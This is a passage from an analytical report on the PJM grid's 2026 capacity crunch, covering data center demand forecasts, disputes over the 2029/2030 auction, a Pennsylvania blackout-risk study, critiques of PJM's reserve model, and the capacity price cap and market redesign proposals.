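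PJM's longer-range warnings draw on those later years. In summer 2026, it told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In June, it had projected a capacity shortfall of 50 to 60 gigawatts within the next decade. These figures are much less certain than the 2028 figure because they include projects whose developers have not signed binding agreements.

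### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

A developer looking for a site may apply to several utilities but build in only one place. The Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the extra applications "ghost projects". Because each application looks plausible to the utility that receives it, PJM may count the same data center more than once.

Ohio offers some evidence of how many requests are speculative. Developers had asked AEP for 38 gigawatts of new connections in its Ohio territory. After state rules required them to pay a non-refundable fee for a formal study to keep their place in line, requests for only 13 gigawatts remained. AEP (2025) reduced that to 11.1 gigawatts to reflect another provision of the same rules. But AEP expected the remaining projects to start drawing power in 2031, so the drop is better evidence about PJM's long-range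 forecast than about its forecast for 2028.

The utilities also applied different tests to their customers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's consumer advocate, objected that the requests were based on "widely varying standards" and together far exceeded national forecasts of data center construction. PJM's review a month later partly supported this objection, at least for non-firm projects.

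A signed agreement makes a data center more likely to be built but doesn't guarantee it. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), pointed to growing difficulty in winning local approval for data centers. A one-year delay can matter a good deal for one auction even if the data center eventually uses all the power its owner requested. In the example above, it would remove all 233 megawatts from the 2028 peak.

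PJM's method can also miss demand. A customer that signs in October is too late for that year's round of requests, and PJM counts most unsigned projects as zero before 2030. Since a very large customer can be ready within 12 to 18 months, a data center could sign in 2026 and open before summer 2028 without appearing in the forecast for the July auction. PJM may also underestimate demand from data centers that run above 70% of capacity, as some appear to do based on AEP's records. PJM noted that the large quantity of firm projects might mean its share of the national market will rise above 40%.

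The best test would compare old forecasts with what data centers actually used. In *Data Center Accuracy Report*, Boyd (2026) explained that PJM promised to do this every May because people often ask how certain the adjustments are. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) uses data from the utilities to compare the forecasts with actual peaks in summer 2025. This comparison helps check assumptions about how fast data centers ramp up, but it can't settle the argument over 2028, which is mostly about sites that were not running in 2025.

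### New rules for the 2027 forecast

PJM's board ordered further changes in January 2026. It wanted state review of the requests, more effort to find duplicates, an outside review and more transparency (Bobbio, 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*). PJM's *Manual 19* (2026) explains the resulting rules, which apply to the forecast due in January 2027.

Utilities must now give PJM details of each customer or campus, including its location, permits, control of the site and financial responsibilities. They must also ask customers without a signed agreement whether they have applied elsewhere, inside or outside PJM. If a customer plans to build at only some of its proposed sites, PJM discounts the request in proportion. For example, if a customer asked three utilities for 300 megawatts each but planned only one data center, PJM would count roughly 100 megawatts at each utility.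 PJM can give more weight to one site if the project has advanced further there.

Before submitting its request, a utility must give state regulators, or whoever oversees its retail rates, a chance to comment. PJM may reject or discount the request if the utility skips this step or withholds customer data. PJM's first draft of the rules, in February, required a firm project to show a verifiable financial commitment, such as collateral or a long-term supply contract, in addition to a signed agreement.

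PJM hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast for 2027 to 2047. The consultants estimate market-wide demand for data centers, then apply constraints including power, materials and regional development. They also add up individual projects and reconcile the two results under several scenarios, as Stover and Patria (2026) described to PJM's members.

PJM compares each utility's total with the consultants' range. If the total falls inside the range, PJM averages it with the other estimates. If it is above the range, PJM leaves it out of the average. If it is below, PJM uses the consultants' figure unless the utility chooses to keep its own lower number. Utilities can therefore hold the forecast down more easily than they can push it up, which corrects for exaggerated requests but gives less protection if utilities become too cautious.

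### The cuts of autumn 2026

Before the new round began, Exelon, which owns the main utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, lowered its total for "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 11 gigawatts on July 30. Twelve utilities and power cooperatives, including Exelon and Dominion, presented their new requests to PJM on September 29.

Exelon's 7-gigawatt reduction lowers the forecast peak for 2028 by much less than 7 gigawatts. At 70% use, those projects would have drawn about 4.9 gigawatts when fully running, which Exelon had assumed would take five or eight years. Even if all of them had opened in summer 2027, they would have added no more than about 1 gigawatt by summer 2028. Lowering the target to 630 megawatts would require much larger cuts for 2028 than Exelon's alone.

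At about 940 megawatts of requirement for each 1,000 of peak demand, and if nothing else changed, moving from a shortfall of 6,831 to one of 630 would take:

*(6,831 − 630) ÷ 0.9401 ≈ 6,600 megawatts off the forecast peak*

That is 4% of the peak. Removing it would leave a forecast of about 159,400 megawatts for summer 2028, slightly less than PJM had forecast in January for summer 2027. Together with the January 2026 cut, this would lower PJM's forecast for summer 2028 by about 11 gigawatts over two years. A revision that large is possible because so much of the growth comes from a few very large customers. It would also be a strong reason to suspect that the next forecast could be too high or too low.

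The forecast is not the only thing that can lower the target. In the June 2026 version of its plan for the purchase, PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM would also subtract:

- new supply under contract to serve demand that arrives in 2028/2029
- new plants for such demand in a resource plan that a state has approved
- large loads that commit to demand response until they have new supply of their own, or through 2032/2033

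Each accredited megawatt of new supply lowers the target by one megawatt, slightly more than cutting the peak by a megawatt does. If an area has more new supply than new demand, it can't use the surplus to lower other areas' targets. Howland linked Jefferies' estimate to the utilities' lower forecasts, but if there were any deals for new supply, the peak would need to fall by less for the target to reach 630 megawatts.

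Jefferies' figure is also the low end of what the analysts thought possible, and PJM had not yet decided which of the utilities' numbers to accept. PJM originally expected its consultants' findings in October. According to PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee*, the consultants presented their forecast on November 2, and PJM listed it again for a meeting on November 24. PJM's timetable, *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (Mooney, 2026), also set November 24 for PJM's own adjustments. The official forecast is due in January 2027.

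### The dispute over the December auction

The next capacity auction, for 2029/2030, comes before that new forecast. PJM set the auction's requirement using the January 2026 forecast, with a peak of about 171,900 megawatts. On August 28, three days before PJM published the auction's parameters, Maryland's People's Counsel, David Lapp, asked PJM to keep the parameters open to revision. He argued that PJM should not buy capacity for a target that a new forecast might prove too high two months later.

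Mills (2026) refused on September 1. Mills wrote that a change would require a waiver from FERC and create uncertainty about the schedule, and that the price would stay at the cap unless demand fell substantially. Mills also pointed to a plan then before FERC under which PJM would leave new large loads out of the demand curve unless they brought their own capacity. The plan would also remove projects that were never going to be built.

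On November 18, consumer advocates asked PJM's board to seek a delay of the auction until PJM had removed the data centers from its forecast. The market monitor also wanted a delay, and estimated that going ahead could cost customers an extra $5 billion to $10 billion. The board declined on November 25. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the auction date in November 2024 and that postponing it so late would disrupt the market. She also argued that removing the data center demand would lead PJM to buy less capacity after two auctions that had fallen short.

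Eight advocates' offices from seven states asked FERC on November 27 to delay the auction until PJM removes data center load or FERC decides the case, and to keep the existing price cap and floor when it is held, according to Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026). Maryland's office called the forecasts "outdated, speculative" and said they ignored recent reports of lower demand. The advocates also asked for a separate auction in which data center companies would pay for the capacity they need. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that they wanted a quick decision because FERC might be unable to order refunds or a new auction once PJM has the results.

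PJM replied on November 30 that this was a "sweeping change", too big for an emergency case opened less than two weeks before the auction. Its lawyers argued that doubts about data centers are no different from other uncertainties in a forecast. On timing, the advocates responded that the 2029/2030 delivery year is still two and a half years away and that PJM held other recent auctions with less lead time.

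PJM has a good case that an ordinary correction to the forecast would not save customers much. The requirement for 2029/2030 is about 9,500 accredited megawatts more than PJM secured in July. To close that gap through the forecast alone, PJM would have to cut the forecast peak by roughly 10,300 megawatts, and by more once it applies the lower plant ratings for that year. New plants would reduce the gap, but they have added little in recent auctions. A cut of 6,600 megawatts, the size Jefferies' estimate implies for 2028, would probably leave the price at the cap.

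The advocates and the monitor, however, want a larger change, the removal of all forecast data center load, which could cut demand enough to lower the price. It could also leave some capacity unsold, which is Conboy's objection. While PJM is short and buys nearly everything on offer, a modest cut in demand changes neither the price nor the amount it buys. PJM's argument that customers would save little therefore applies to a small correction, while its reliability argument applies to removing all the data center load. A separate auction could secure the unsold capacity for data centers, but until PJM set one up, the region would have fewer plants under commitment.

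As of December 5, 2026, bidding in the auction was due to run from December 9 to 15. Voltgrid News had found no order from FERC by November 30. Unless FERC steps in, PJM will buy capacity for 2029/2030 using the January 2026 forecast, about a month before it publishes a new one.

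## The Pennsylvania study of blackout risk and the dispute over PJM's reserve model

The July 2026 auction ended 6,831 megawatts below PJM's requirement, but that figure doesn't show how much more often customers could lose power. On September 14, 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission released one estimate, in a study done for it by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics. The study found that under PJM's January 2026 demand forecast, the region could expect supply shortages on 0.59 days a year in 2030, almost six times PJM's limit of 0.1. In the worst case, shortages would occur on more than 13 days a year. By contrast, the research firm SemiAnalysis had argued a month before the study's release that PJM's reserve model leaves out almost 4 gigawatts of capacity at existing plants.

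### What loss of load expectation counts

Both the 0.59 and the 0.1 are values of a measure called loss of load expectation. A computer model simulates a year many times over, with different weather and plant breakdowns, and counts the days on which supply falls short of demand:

*loss of load expectation = simulated days with a shortage ÷ simulated years*

If 1,000 simulated years contain 100 days with a shortage, the result is 0.1 days per year. With 590 such days it is 0.59, or about one every 20 months. If shortages were independent, 0.59 would mean a 45% chance of at least one in a given year, compared with about 10% at PJM's standard of 0.1. In practice shortages tend to cluster in the same cold spell, so more years would pass without any and the bad years would have several.

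The count doesn't measure how long a shortage lasts or how many people it affects, but PJM's simulation of a system exactly at the standard gives a rough indication of both. The simulation averaged 0.348 hours of shortage and 1,800 megawatt-hours of unmet demand per year. That works out to about three and a half hours per shortage day, with roughly 5,200 megawatts of demand unmet, or about 3% of the forecast peak.

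If the shortages in Synapse's 2030 result were no worse than that, and utilities spread the outages evenly, the average customer would lose about four minutes of power a year. The shortages would probably be worse, because a system with thinner reserves runs short for longer and by larger amounts. The outages would also come in extreme weather, when people most need heating or cooling.

The measure covers only the supply of power to the high-voltage grid. Synapse noted in an earlier study of PJM that its analysis did not cover local distribution lines, where most everyday outages begin.

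### Three futures for 2030

Synapse worked with Mondre Energy and Aspen Technologies on the study. The team used a capacity expansion model to project which plants developers would build and owners would close through 2040. It then used a resource adequacy model to test the resulting system for shortages through 2030. The team ran three scenarios.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | 2027 through 2030 | Shortage days per year in 2030 |
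|---|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No new data centers after 2026 | Meets the standard | Below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's January 2026 forecast; no further policy action; supply improves gradually through 2040 | Misses the standard | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data centers than PJM forecasts; constrained supply through 2040 | Misses the standard | 13.20 |

The Reference result of 0.59 is for 2030, while the 6,831-megawatt shortfall is for 2028/2029. The risk in 2028 is probably well below 0.59, though above 0.1. Synapse found that the region would miss the standard in 2028 too, but it attributed the 0.59 mainly to a surge in data center additions in 2030. A PJM reserve study (2025), which used an older and higher demand forecast, projected that the deficit would grow from 4,189 accredited megawatts in 2028/2029 to 17,830 in 2030/2031.

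The worst case makes much more extreme assumptions. Data centers would add more than 200 terawatt-hours of annual demand between 2029 and 2030, compared with the roughly 150 that all of Pennsylvania used in 2025. That increase equals about 23 gigawatts of constant demand. PJM had judged that the market evidence supported up to about 30 gigawatts of total data center growth by 2030. From 2031 through 2040, local generators would fall between 2% and 19% short of the electricity PJM needed. Utilities and regulators would presumably stop connecting data centers well before that point, so the scenario is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast. Because it changes demand and supply together, it is also hard to tell how much of the 13.20 comes from each.

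News coverage still led with this scenario. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) put it in its opening summary. The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace* (2026) opened with rolling blackouts on more than 13 days a year, although a day of modeled shortage does not always end in a blackout. The Reference result is worrying on its own. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told The Express that it meant "running the grid at the red line."

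Pennsylvania's politicians mostly accepted the findings but argued over who was to blame. A spokesperson for the House majority leader, a Democrat, said Senate Republicans had ignored bills to speed up new power generation. The Republican leader of the Senate pointed to a former Democratic governor's decision to join a regional carbon trading program. Synapse's scenarios don't settle that argument, but only the one without new data centers meets the standard, which suggests that data center growth affects the 2030 result more than either party's record on power plants.

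### Whether the demand will arrive

Synapse took the demand in its Reference scenario directly from PJM, so any error in PJM's forecast also affects the result. *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (O'Leary, 2026), published by the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank, makes this its main objection to the study. PJM expects its peak demand to rise from below 160 gigawatts to more than 250 by 2046. The analytics company Enverus expects only about half as much growth, and its forecast differs most from PJM's over the next five years, the period Synapse tested for shortages.

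According to O'Leary, a PJM spokesperson agreed with the study's findings, but this is weak confirmation because the study starts from PJM's own numbers. Utilities have lowered their data center forecasts since Synapse did its work. None of the three scenarios covers half of PJM's growth. The result for that case would lie between the No New Data Centers result and 0.59, probably nearer the lower end, because the risk of a shortage rises faster than the size of the gap.

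The critique is less convincing where it treats PJM's 20% reserve margin as a cushion against forecasting errors. PJM sets that margin to cover extreme weather and plant failures. The 0.59 also already accounts for any spare capacity the region would have in 2030, so the reserve adds no further protection.

The cost of building too much is easier to show. The Guernsey gas plant in Ohio, which opened in 2023, cost $907 per kilowatt. Developers of the East Riverside plant, announced for Fayette County, Pennsylvania, expect to pay $3,467 per kilowatt. If PJM and the states commit customers to plants at that price and the data centers don't come, customers will pay for the plants for decades.

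### What operators do before they disconnect anyone

When PJM expects to run short, it issues alerts, usually a day ahead, and asks plant owners to postpone maintenance. If that isn't enough, its operators have several more steps, which they take in roughly this order:

1. Demand response: PJM calls on customers who have agreed, for payment, to cut their use.
2. Imports: PJM buys emergency power from neighboring grids, if they have any to spare.
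3. Public appeals: PJM and the utilities ask everyone to conserve.
4. Voltage reduction: utilities lower the voltage on their lines by a few percent, so that many devices draw less power.
5. Rotating outages: PJM tells each utility how many megawatts to disconnect, and the utility switches off groups of customers in turn.

If a large plant or line fails suddenly, operators may have to skip some of the steps. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM used demand response and a public appeal, and did not order rotating outages.

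PJM's reserve model already includes the first two steps. It counts demand response as supply and sets help from neighboring grids at 1.5% of the peak, or about 2,500 megawatts for 2028/2029. So neither can cover a shortage that appears in the model, unless the neighbors can send more than PJM assumes. They could also have less to send if a storm covers the eastern United States. Public appeals and lower voltage are not capacity, but they could be enough to keep everyone connected on a day with a small shortage.

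Before the summer of 2026, PJM planned a drill of these emergency procedures, and its seasonal study found no reliability concerns even with demand at 169,128 megawatts, according to a PJM readiness presentation (2026). That is more than the 165,954 megawatts PJM forecasts for an ordinary peak in 2028. High summer demand alone is therefore unlikely to cause outages, and the greater danger is a cold spell in which many plants fail at once.

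The Energy Department can also order power plants to run in an emergency under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In May 2025 it used this power to keep two units at the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia from retiring on schedule. It has since argued in court that an emergency need not be imminent to justify keeping coal plants open, Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reported. If courts accept that argument, the department could use such orders against a shortage forecast years ahead. PJM's reserve study for 2027/2028 left out plants with announced closing dates before June 2028. A federal order that delayed one of those closures could provide supply that PJM had not counted on, but these orders can't add new plants.

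### SemiAnalysis's case against the reserve model

Synapse's study takes PJM's demand forecast as given. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and data center industries, questioned how PJM counts supply. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, described a six-month effort to reconstruct the model behind PJM's reserve margin and plant ratings. They concluded that PJM's existing plants could supply 3.8 gigawatts more than PJM credits them with, or 56% of the July 2026 shortfall.

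The disagreement involves how PJM's model pairs weather with plant failures. PJM starts with 31 years of weather and shifts each year's weather to 13 positions in the calendar, which produces 403 versions of a year's demand. For each simulated day, PJM randomly picks a day since 2012 with a similar temperature and assumes that plants perform as they did then. Using one day's record for all plants preserves the tendency of gas plants to fail together in extreme cold.

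Boswall and colleagues allege two errors, both of which matter most in winter. Gas turbines produce more power in cold weather because cold air is denser, but PJM doesn't credit them with the extra output. A turbine that can produce 100 megawatts on a hot afternoon and 110 on a freezing morning would count as a 100-megawatt turbine on both. They also argue that PJM gives too little weight to the work plant owners have done since Elliott to protect equipment from the cold, which federal rules now require.

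The second problem comes from the random draw. Suppose PJM had records of ten days at a certain very low temperature, one of them from Elliott. The model would repeat Elliott's failures on about a tenth of simulated days that cold, even if the plants that failed had since fixed their equipment. Adding records from later cold days would reduce that share only slowly.

SemiAnalysis estimates that these errors cost customers about $12 billion over two delivery years. It calculates that with better modeling, PJM would have paid $6.7 billion less for 2025/2026 while buying only 14 megawatts less capacity, and $4.9 billion less for 2026/2027 while buying 800 megawatts less. Such large savings are possible because every seller receives the same price. Spread over the roughly 135,000 megawatts that PJM buys in an auction, $6.7 billion comes to $136 per megawatt-day, about half of the $269.92 that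 most of the region paid for 2025/2026.

The firm has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells an energy model to clients, gives only those clients access to its live reconstruction of PJM's study, and explains its method only to paying subscribers.

### What public documents confirm

PJM does not appear to have replied publicly to SemiAnalysis. The closest thing to an independent assessment of the model came out eight months before the critique. PJM had hired the consulting firm E3 to review the model at the direction of PJM's board, and *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it "fit for purpose" and consistent with industry practice. PJM paid for the review, and E3 develops a similar model of its own, but the review still listed 14 possible improvements.

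Two findings by Ming and colleagues support SemiAnalysis's main points. They confirmed that PJM's model limits plants to what they can produce in summer peak conditions, and suggested seasonal or daily ratings instead. They also found that the model treats old and recent performance as equally likely, which may misrepresent plants that have since made improvements. They proposed giving old failures less weight as plants go through new events in similar weather. SemiAnalysis therefore identified real features of the model, and PJM knew about them by December 2025.

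E3's summary gives no megawatt figure for either flaw, and it describes others that could make PJM look safer than it is. For example, the model does not capture plant problems that last several days, although the reviewers expected this to have little effect in the near term. A fair correction would have to address both the flaws that overstate risk and those that understate it. Extra winter output helps only if transmission lines can deliver it, which PJM would need to test.

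SemiAnalysis has a weaker case when it calls the model a black box. PJM publishes a long annual study with the model's inputs, results and an outline of its code, as well as a rulebook for its members, Manual 20A, which took effect in June 2024 (PJM, 2024). Ming and colleagues thought PJM's openness set a standard for other markets, but they urged it to publish data on the hours that drive its results. Outsiders can't fully check the plant ratings without those data.

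Higher ratings usually raise the requirement too, so the 3.8 gigawatts would close 56% of the gap only if SemiAnalysis measured the gain after recalculating the requirement. In PJM's 2025 study, for example, the new treatment of demand response added 4,662 megawatts of accredited supply but improved the balance by only 705 megawatts. Extra winter output from gas plants could bring a larger net gain because the model now leaves that supply out, but the net gain would still be smaller than the increase in ratings.

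The July auction may also have included part of the correction already, since higher ratings gave gas plants about 2,800 more accredited megawatts. Subtracting all 3.8 gigawatts from the July shortfall could count some of that improvement twice.

The $12 billion figure is the hardest to verify. It depends on the reconstructed model and on the assumption that sellers would have made the same offers under different ratings. It also covers only years when the region had roughly enough capacity, so a modest increase in supply could have lowered the price substantially. For 2028/2029, another 3.8 gigawatts would still leave PJM about 3 gigawatts short. The price would probably stay at the cap, and customers would gain mainly from a smaller emergency purchase.

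How PJM models winter will matter more as the plant fleet changes. The 2025 study projects that the target reserve margin will climb from 19.1% in 2026/2027 to 32.7% in 2035/2036, while the average plant's accreditation falls from 77% to 67%. This is partly because new solar farms add a lot of installed capacity but little power on winter mornings and evenings. If PJM underestimates what gas plants can do in the cold, customers will pay for more and more capacity they don't need, but if it overestimates their output, the region will be short of power in winter, when PJM expects most of its outages.

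## The cap on capacity prices and the argument over redesigning the market

A temporary price cap has limited what PJM pays for capacity since the July 2025 auction. In the July 2026 auction, the cap kept the cost at $16.4 billion instead of an estimated $29.7 billion, and it excluded almost none of the supply that sellers offered. But its critics doubt that developers will build power plants for a market in which regulators step in whenever prices get high.

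### How PJM came to cap the price

In most of the region, the price of capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/2025 to $269.92 for 2025/2026, while the reserve margin fell only from 20.4% to 18.5%. PJM had also changed how it rated plants and brought Dominion's customers back into the auction, so data centers were probably not the only reason for the price increase.

On December 30, 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint at FERC alleging that the market's prices were unjust and unreasonable. In April 2025, FERC accepted a settlement that would keep the price PJM paid between about $175 and about $325 in the next two auctions, according to *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

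The floor protects plant owners if prices collapse. At $175, it is higher than the regional prices in all seven auctions for 2018/2019 through 2024/2025, which ranged from $28.92 to $164.77. This comparison somewhat overstates the floor's benefit to owners, because most plants now have fewer accredited megawatts to sell than they did under the old ratings.

PJM's board asked its members in January 2026 whether to keep the cap and floor for two more auctions. On the same day, the 13 governors in the region and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council published a joint statement that called for protecting consumers from the cost of data center growth. PJM's members were divided on the extension, but PJM filed it on February 27, and FERC approved it in April. The cap and floor now cover four auctions, ending with the December 2026 auction for 2029/2030.

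The table gives the price in most of the region at each auction since 2024/2025, along with the results of PJM's simulations without the cap and floor.

| Delivery year | Price ($ per megawatt-day) | Simulated price without cap and floor | Cost at the auction price ($ billion) | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | 28.92 | No cap | 2.2 | 20.4% |
| 2025/2026 | 269.92 | No cap | 14.7 | 18.5% |
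| 2026/2027 | 329.17 (at the cap) | 388.57 | 16.1 | 18.9% |
| 2027/2028 | 333.44 (at the cap) | 529.80 | 16.4 | 14.9% |
| 2028/2029 | 325.00 (at the cap) | 554.72 | 16.4 | 14.7% |

Shapiro's office estimated that the cap would save customers $18 billion in the first two delivery years and $27 billion in the next two. PJM's simulations imply savings of a little under $13 billion in the first two, because the cap made only a modest difference in the July 2025 auction. The $27 billion estimate looks more realistic, since the July 2026 auction alone accounts for $13.3 billion. Actual savings on bills will be lower than any of these figures, because some suppliers don't pay the auction price for all their capacity.

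### What the uncapped simulation shows

PJM estimated the cap's effect on the July 2026 auction by rerunning the auction with the same offers and its ordinary demand curve. The price came to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in ComEd, the northern Illinois zone that includes Chicago. PJM would have bought 138,394.6 accredited megawatts, compared with 138,317.8 in the real auction. The reserve margin would have been 14.8% instead of 14.7%.

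That is $13.3 billion for 76.8 megawatts, or about $173 million for each extra megawatt. By some recent estimates, a new combined-cycle gas plant costs about $3 million per megawatt to build. The same $13.3 billion would pay for roughly 4,400 megawatts of such plants, which would fill about half of the shortfall at PJM's current rating for them. But in an auction, most of the money goes to existing plants, because every seller receives the same price.

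The simulated price came from PJM's demand curve rather than from sellers' offers, because PJM bought every megawatt it could accept in the simulation. That curve depends on an estimate of what a new plant costs. Sellers of all but 76.8 megawatts had made offers that PJM could accept at $325, in some cases because PJM had limited what owners of existing plants could ask.

ComEd's higher price reflects its shrinking ability to import power. Without a cap, sellers in its zone would have received about $3.4 billion more. In the simulation of the previous auction, Dominion's zone had the higher price, at $542.83 compared with $529.80 elsewhere. Under the cap, a developer choosing between Chicago and Ohio sees the same capacity price in both.

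The simulation can't show how sellers would have changed their offers if they had known there would be no cap, and PJM notes that it does not know either. Some owners might have asked for more, which would have raised the price further or left capacity unsold. Others might have offered projects that they held back, signed up more flexible customers or kept an old plant open. PJM warns that a cap set below its demand curve can reduce investment. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the cap excluded little of the supply on offer, but it provides almost no evidence of how much supply the cap discouraged beforehand.

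### Whether higher prices would bring in new supply

Supporters of the cap argue that developers can't respond to a higher price in time. PJM held the July auction 23 months before the delivery year. Lahvis and colleagues cite research finding that planning and permitting alone take at least three and a half years for conventional plants, while a data center can be running in two or three. Manufacturers had orders for 110 gigawatts of gas turbines at the end of 2025 but could build only 60 to 70, and a new combined-cycle plant may take five years or more to come online. Between 2023 and 2025, developers blamed state or local permits in 29% of the projects for which they asked PJM for more time, and their supply chain in 23%. PJM gave similar reasons when it asked FERC to extend the cap.

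If new power plants can't start operating by 2028, a higher price mainly transfers money from customers to the owners of existing plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply. Governors and consumer advocates therefore see little reason to let the price rise until PJM finds a way to pay for new plants without paying every existing plant the same price.

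Opponents reply that the price needs to rise during a shortage. During PJM's consultation on the extension, they argued that the market was failing to attract enough supply and that PJM should let the price climb to the top of its demand curve. Plant owners would benefit from a higher price, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. Independent developers pay for most new plants in PJM out of what they expect to earn in its markets. According to the market monitor, market revenue funded 96.3% of the capacity that won commitments in the auctions for 2025/2026 through 2027/2028 but wasn't yet running at the time. Those developers have less reason to build if regulators hold prices down during shortages and let them fall during surpluses.

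Several estimates of building costs are above the cap. Using construction costs that are now out of date, PJM estimated that a new combustion turbine needs $663 per megawatt-day in revenue in its first year, and a combined-cycle plant needs $813. These figures are not directly comparable to the cap, because a plant also earns money from selling energy. The consulting firm Brattle subtracted those earnings and got estimates from less than $200 to more than $500. Brattle also estimated the price an investor would need to enter the 2028/2029 auction at today's high building costs, if cheaper plants were expected to lower prices later. Those estimates ranged from $633 to $3,040.

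Removing the cap would not have come close to paying for a new gas plant either. Suppose that a combined-cycle plant costs $3 million per megawatt and PJM accredits it at 78%:

- At $325, each installed megawatt earns about $92,500 a year, or 3.1% of what it cost to build.
- At $554.72, it earns about $157,900, or 5.3%.

The developer would have to recover the rest from energy sales and future auctions, where prices are not guaranteed. Lahvis and colleagues concluded that prices set one year at a time are not enough to attract the investment the region needs.

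A plant ordered in 2026 with a five-year lead time would open in 2031, after the cap is due to expire, so the cap will not directly reduce what the plant earns. It can still deter the developer, who may reasonably expect regulators to cap prices again in the next shortage. In its May 2026 report on the market, PJM called this a "credibility trap," in which high prices are necessary to attract investment but make electricity unaffordable, and the political response makes investors doubt that high prices will last. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop," as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

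A higher price could more quickly attract supply that doesn't require a new turbine. A factory can agree to cut its power use within months, and the owner of an aging coal plant can decide to keep it open for another year. This is the best reason to think that the cap has reduced the region's capacity for 2028/2029, though the size of the reduction is unclear from the auction results. New plants and upgrades contributed much more in July 2025, the first auction after the price spike, than in the two that followed, but the cap already applied in July 2025 and the auctions came only months apart.

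For 2028/2029, the evidence favors the cap. Even if an uncapped price had drawn out another 1,000 megawatts, customers would have paid more than $13 million per additional megawatt for a single year of service. The case for the cap weakens with each extension, because a cap that lasts a decade would affect plants that developers could have built in that time. The 2030/2031 auction, due in May 2027, will be the first without a cap since July 2024 unless PJM and FERC extend the cap again.

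### PJM's three proposals for a different market

In *Powering Reliability through Market Design*, published on May 6, 2026, PJM concluded that the current market cannot secure enough capacity today or in the future. It set out three possible changes without choosing among them. States could combine the changes, and each would take a different length of time to put in place.

Utilities and retail suppliers, or PJM on their behalf, would buy more capacity under **long-term contracts**. A developer with a guaranteed income can borrow more cheaply, and customers with a fixed price are less exposed to high auction prices. PJM is already moving in this direction with its planned backstop procurement, which would offer new plants a fixed price for 15 years. The drawback is that customers would take on a risk that plant owners bear now, because they would have to keep paying for a plant under contract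 even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

**Different levels of reliability.** PJM buys enough capacity to give every customer the same protection against shortages. Under this proposal, some customers would accept being cut off earlier, so new data centers could connect before there is enough capacity to serve them at all times. PJM's operators currently order emergency outages by area and substation and cannot single out one customer, so states and utilities would have to arrange the cuts. Yury Dvorkin and Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins University estimated in March 2026 that connecting data centers on these terms would cost the system $15 billion to $16 billion a year less than guaranteeing them full service.

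PJM compares capacity to an insurance premium that customers pay every day. It suggests lowering that premium and allowing high energy prices only when the grid is under stress, so plants would earn less from capacity and more from selling electricity when it is scarce. This would reward plants that run in a cold spell and give large customers a reason to use less. It would also make costs less predictable, although suppliers could protect themselves by signing contracts in advance. This change alone seems unlikely to get PJM out of the credibility trap, because governors who objected to $269.92 per megawatt-day would probably also object to a week of extreme energy prices in January.

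New Jersey's investigation, published in August 2026, largely supported PJM's diagnosis. The state legislature had ordered it a year earlier, after the price increases, to determine whether the capacity market was providing reliable power at the lowest cost. Lahvis and colleagues concluded that the market had done so in the past but could not under current conditions. They thought new plants needed longer commitments, but wanted data centers to bear the costs and risks because data centers are the main reason the region needs more capacity.

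They were also more sympathetic to the politicians than PJM was. In their view, capping prices can be reasonable when permits and equipment shortages block new supply. This is a fair criticism of the credibility trap, which holds only if investors would have responded had governments left the market alone. New Jersey has its own reasons to be wary of PJM's auctions. The state opposed the current capacity market when PJM created it and later tried to buy its own capacity through long-term contracts, but a federal court ended the attempt in *PPL EnergyPlus v. Solomon*.

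### Utilities that want plants and states that might leave

Some utilities want to own power plants again, which would bring back part of the system that existed before the markets. A utility with state approval could build a plant and recover its cost through regulated rates. It would not need to predict capacity prices ten years ahead, so it could build when an independent developer would not. Customers would carry the risk for the life of the plant, which is longer than under the 15-year contracts in PJM's plan.

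To let utilities own power plants, states that introduced competition would have to reconsider their laws separating power generation from electricity delivery. New Jersey, for example, required utilities to separate the two businesses in a 1999 law. FERC had opened the transmission network to competitors in 1996, expecting independent companies to build plants for much less than customers were paying for the utilities' plants. Utility ownership would give up some of that competition, and utilities would still have to wait for the same turbines and permits as everyone else.

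Governors have also threatened to take their states out of PJM. Shapiro made that threat in January 2025. That September, 11 states announced plans for a governors' collaborative to press PJM for changes, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *11 State Governors Put Pressure on the PJM* (2025). The governors wanted a bigger role in choosing PJM's board and the right to file proposals with FERC. Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, joined Shapiro in warning that their states could leave, according to Particle News' *11 governors launch PJM collaborative press for faster reforms or possible exit*.

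Leaving PJM would not give a state any more power plants. Its utilities, which are the actual members of PJM, would have to withdraw and find enough capacity on their own or in another market. The threat to leave has probably been more useful for winning concessions. Shapiro won the price cap within four months of filing the complaint, and the White House supported the governors when PJM extended it.

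### Who can propose a new rule

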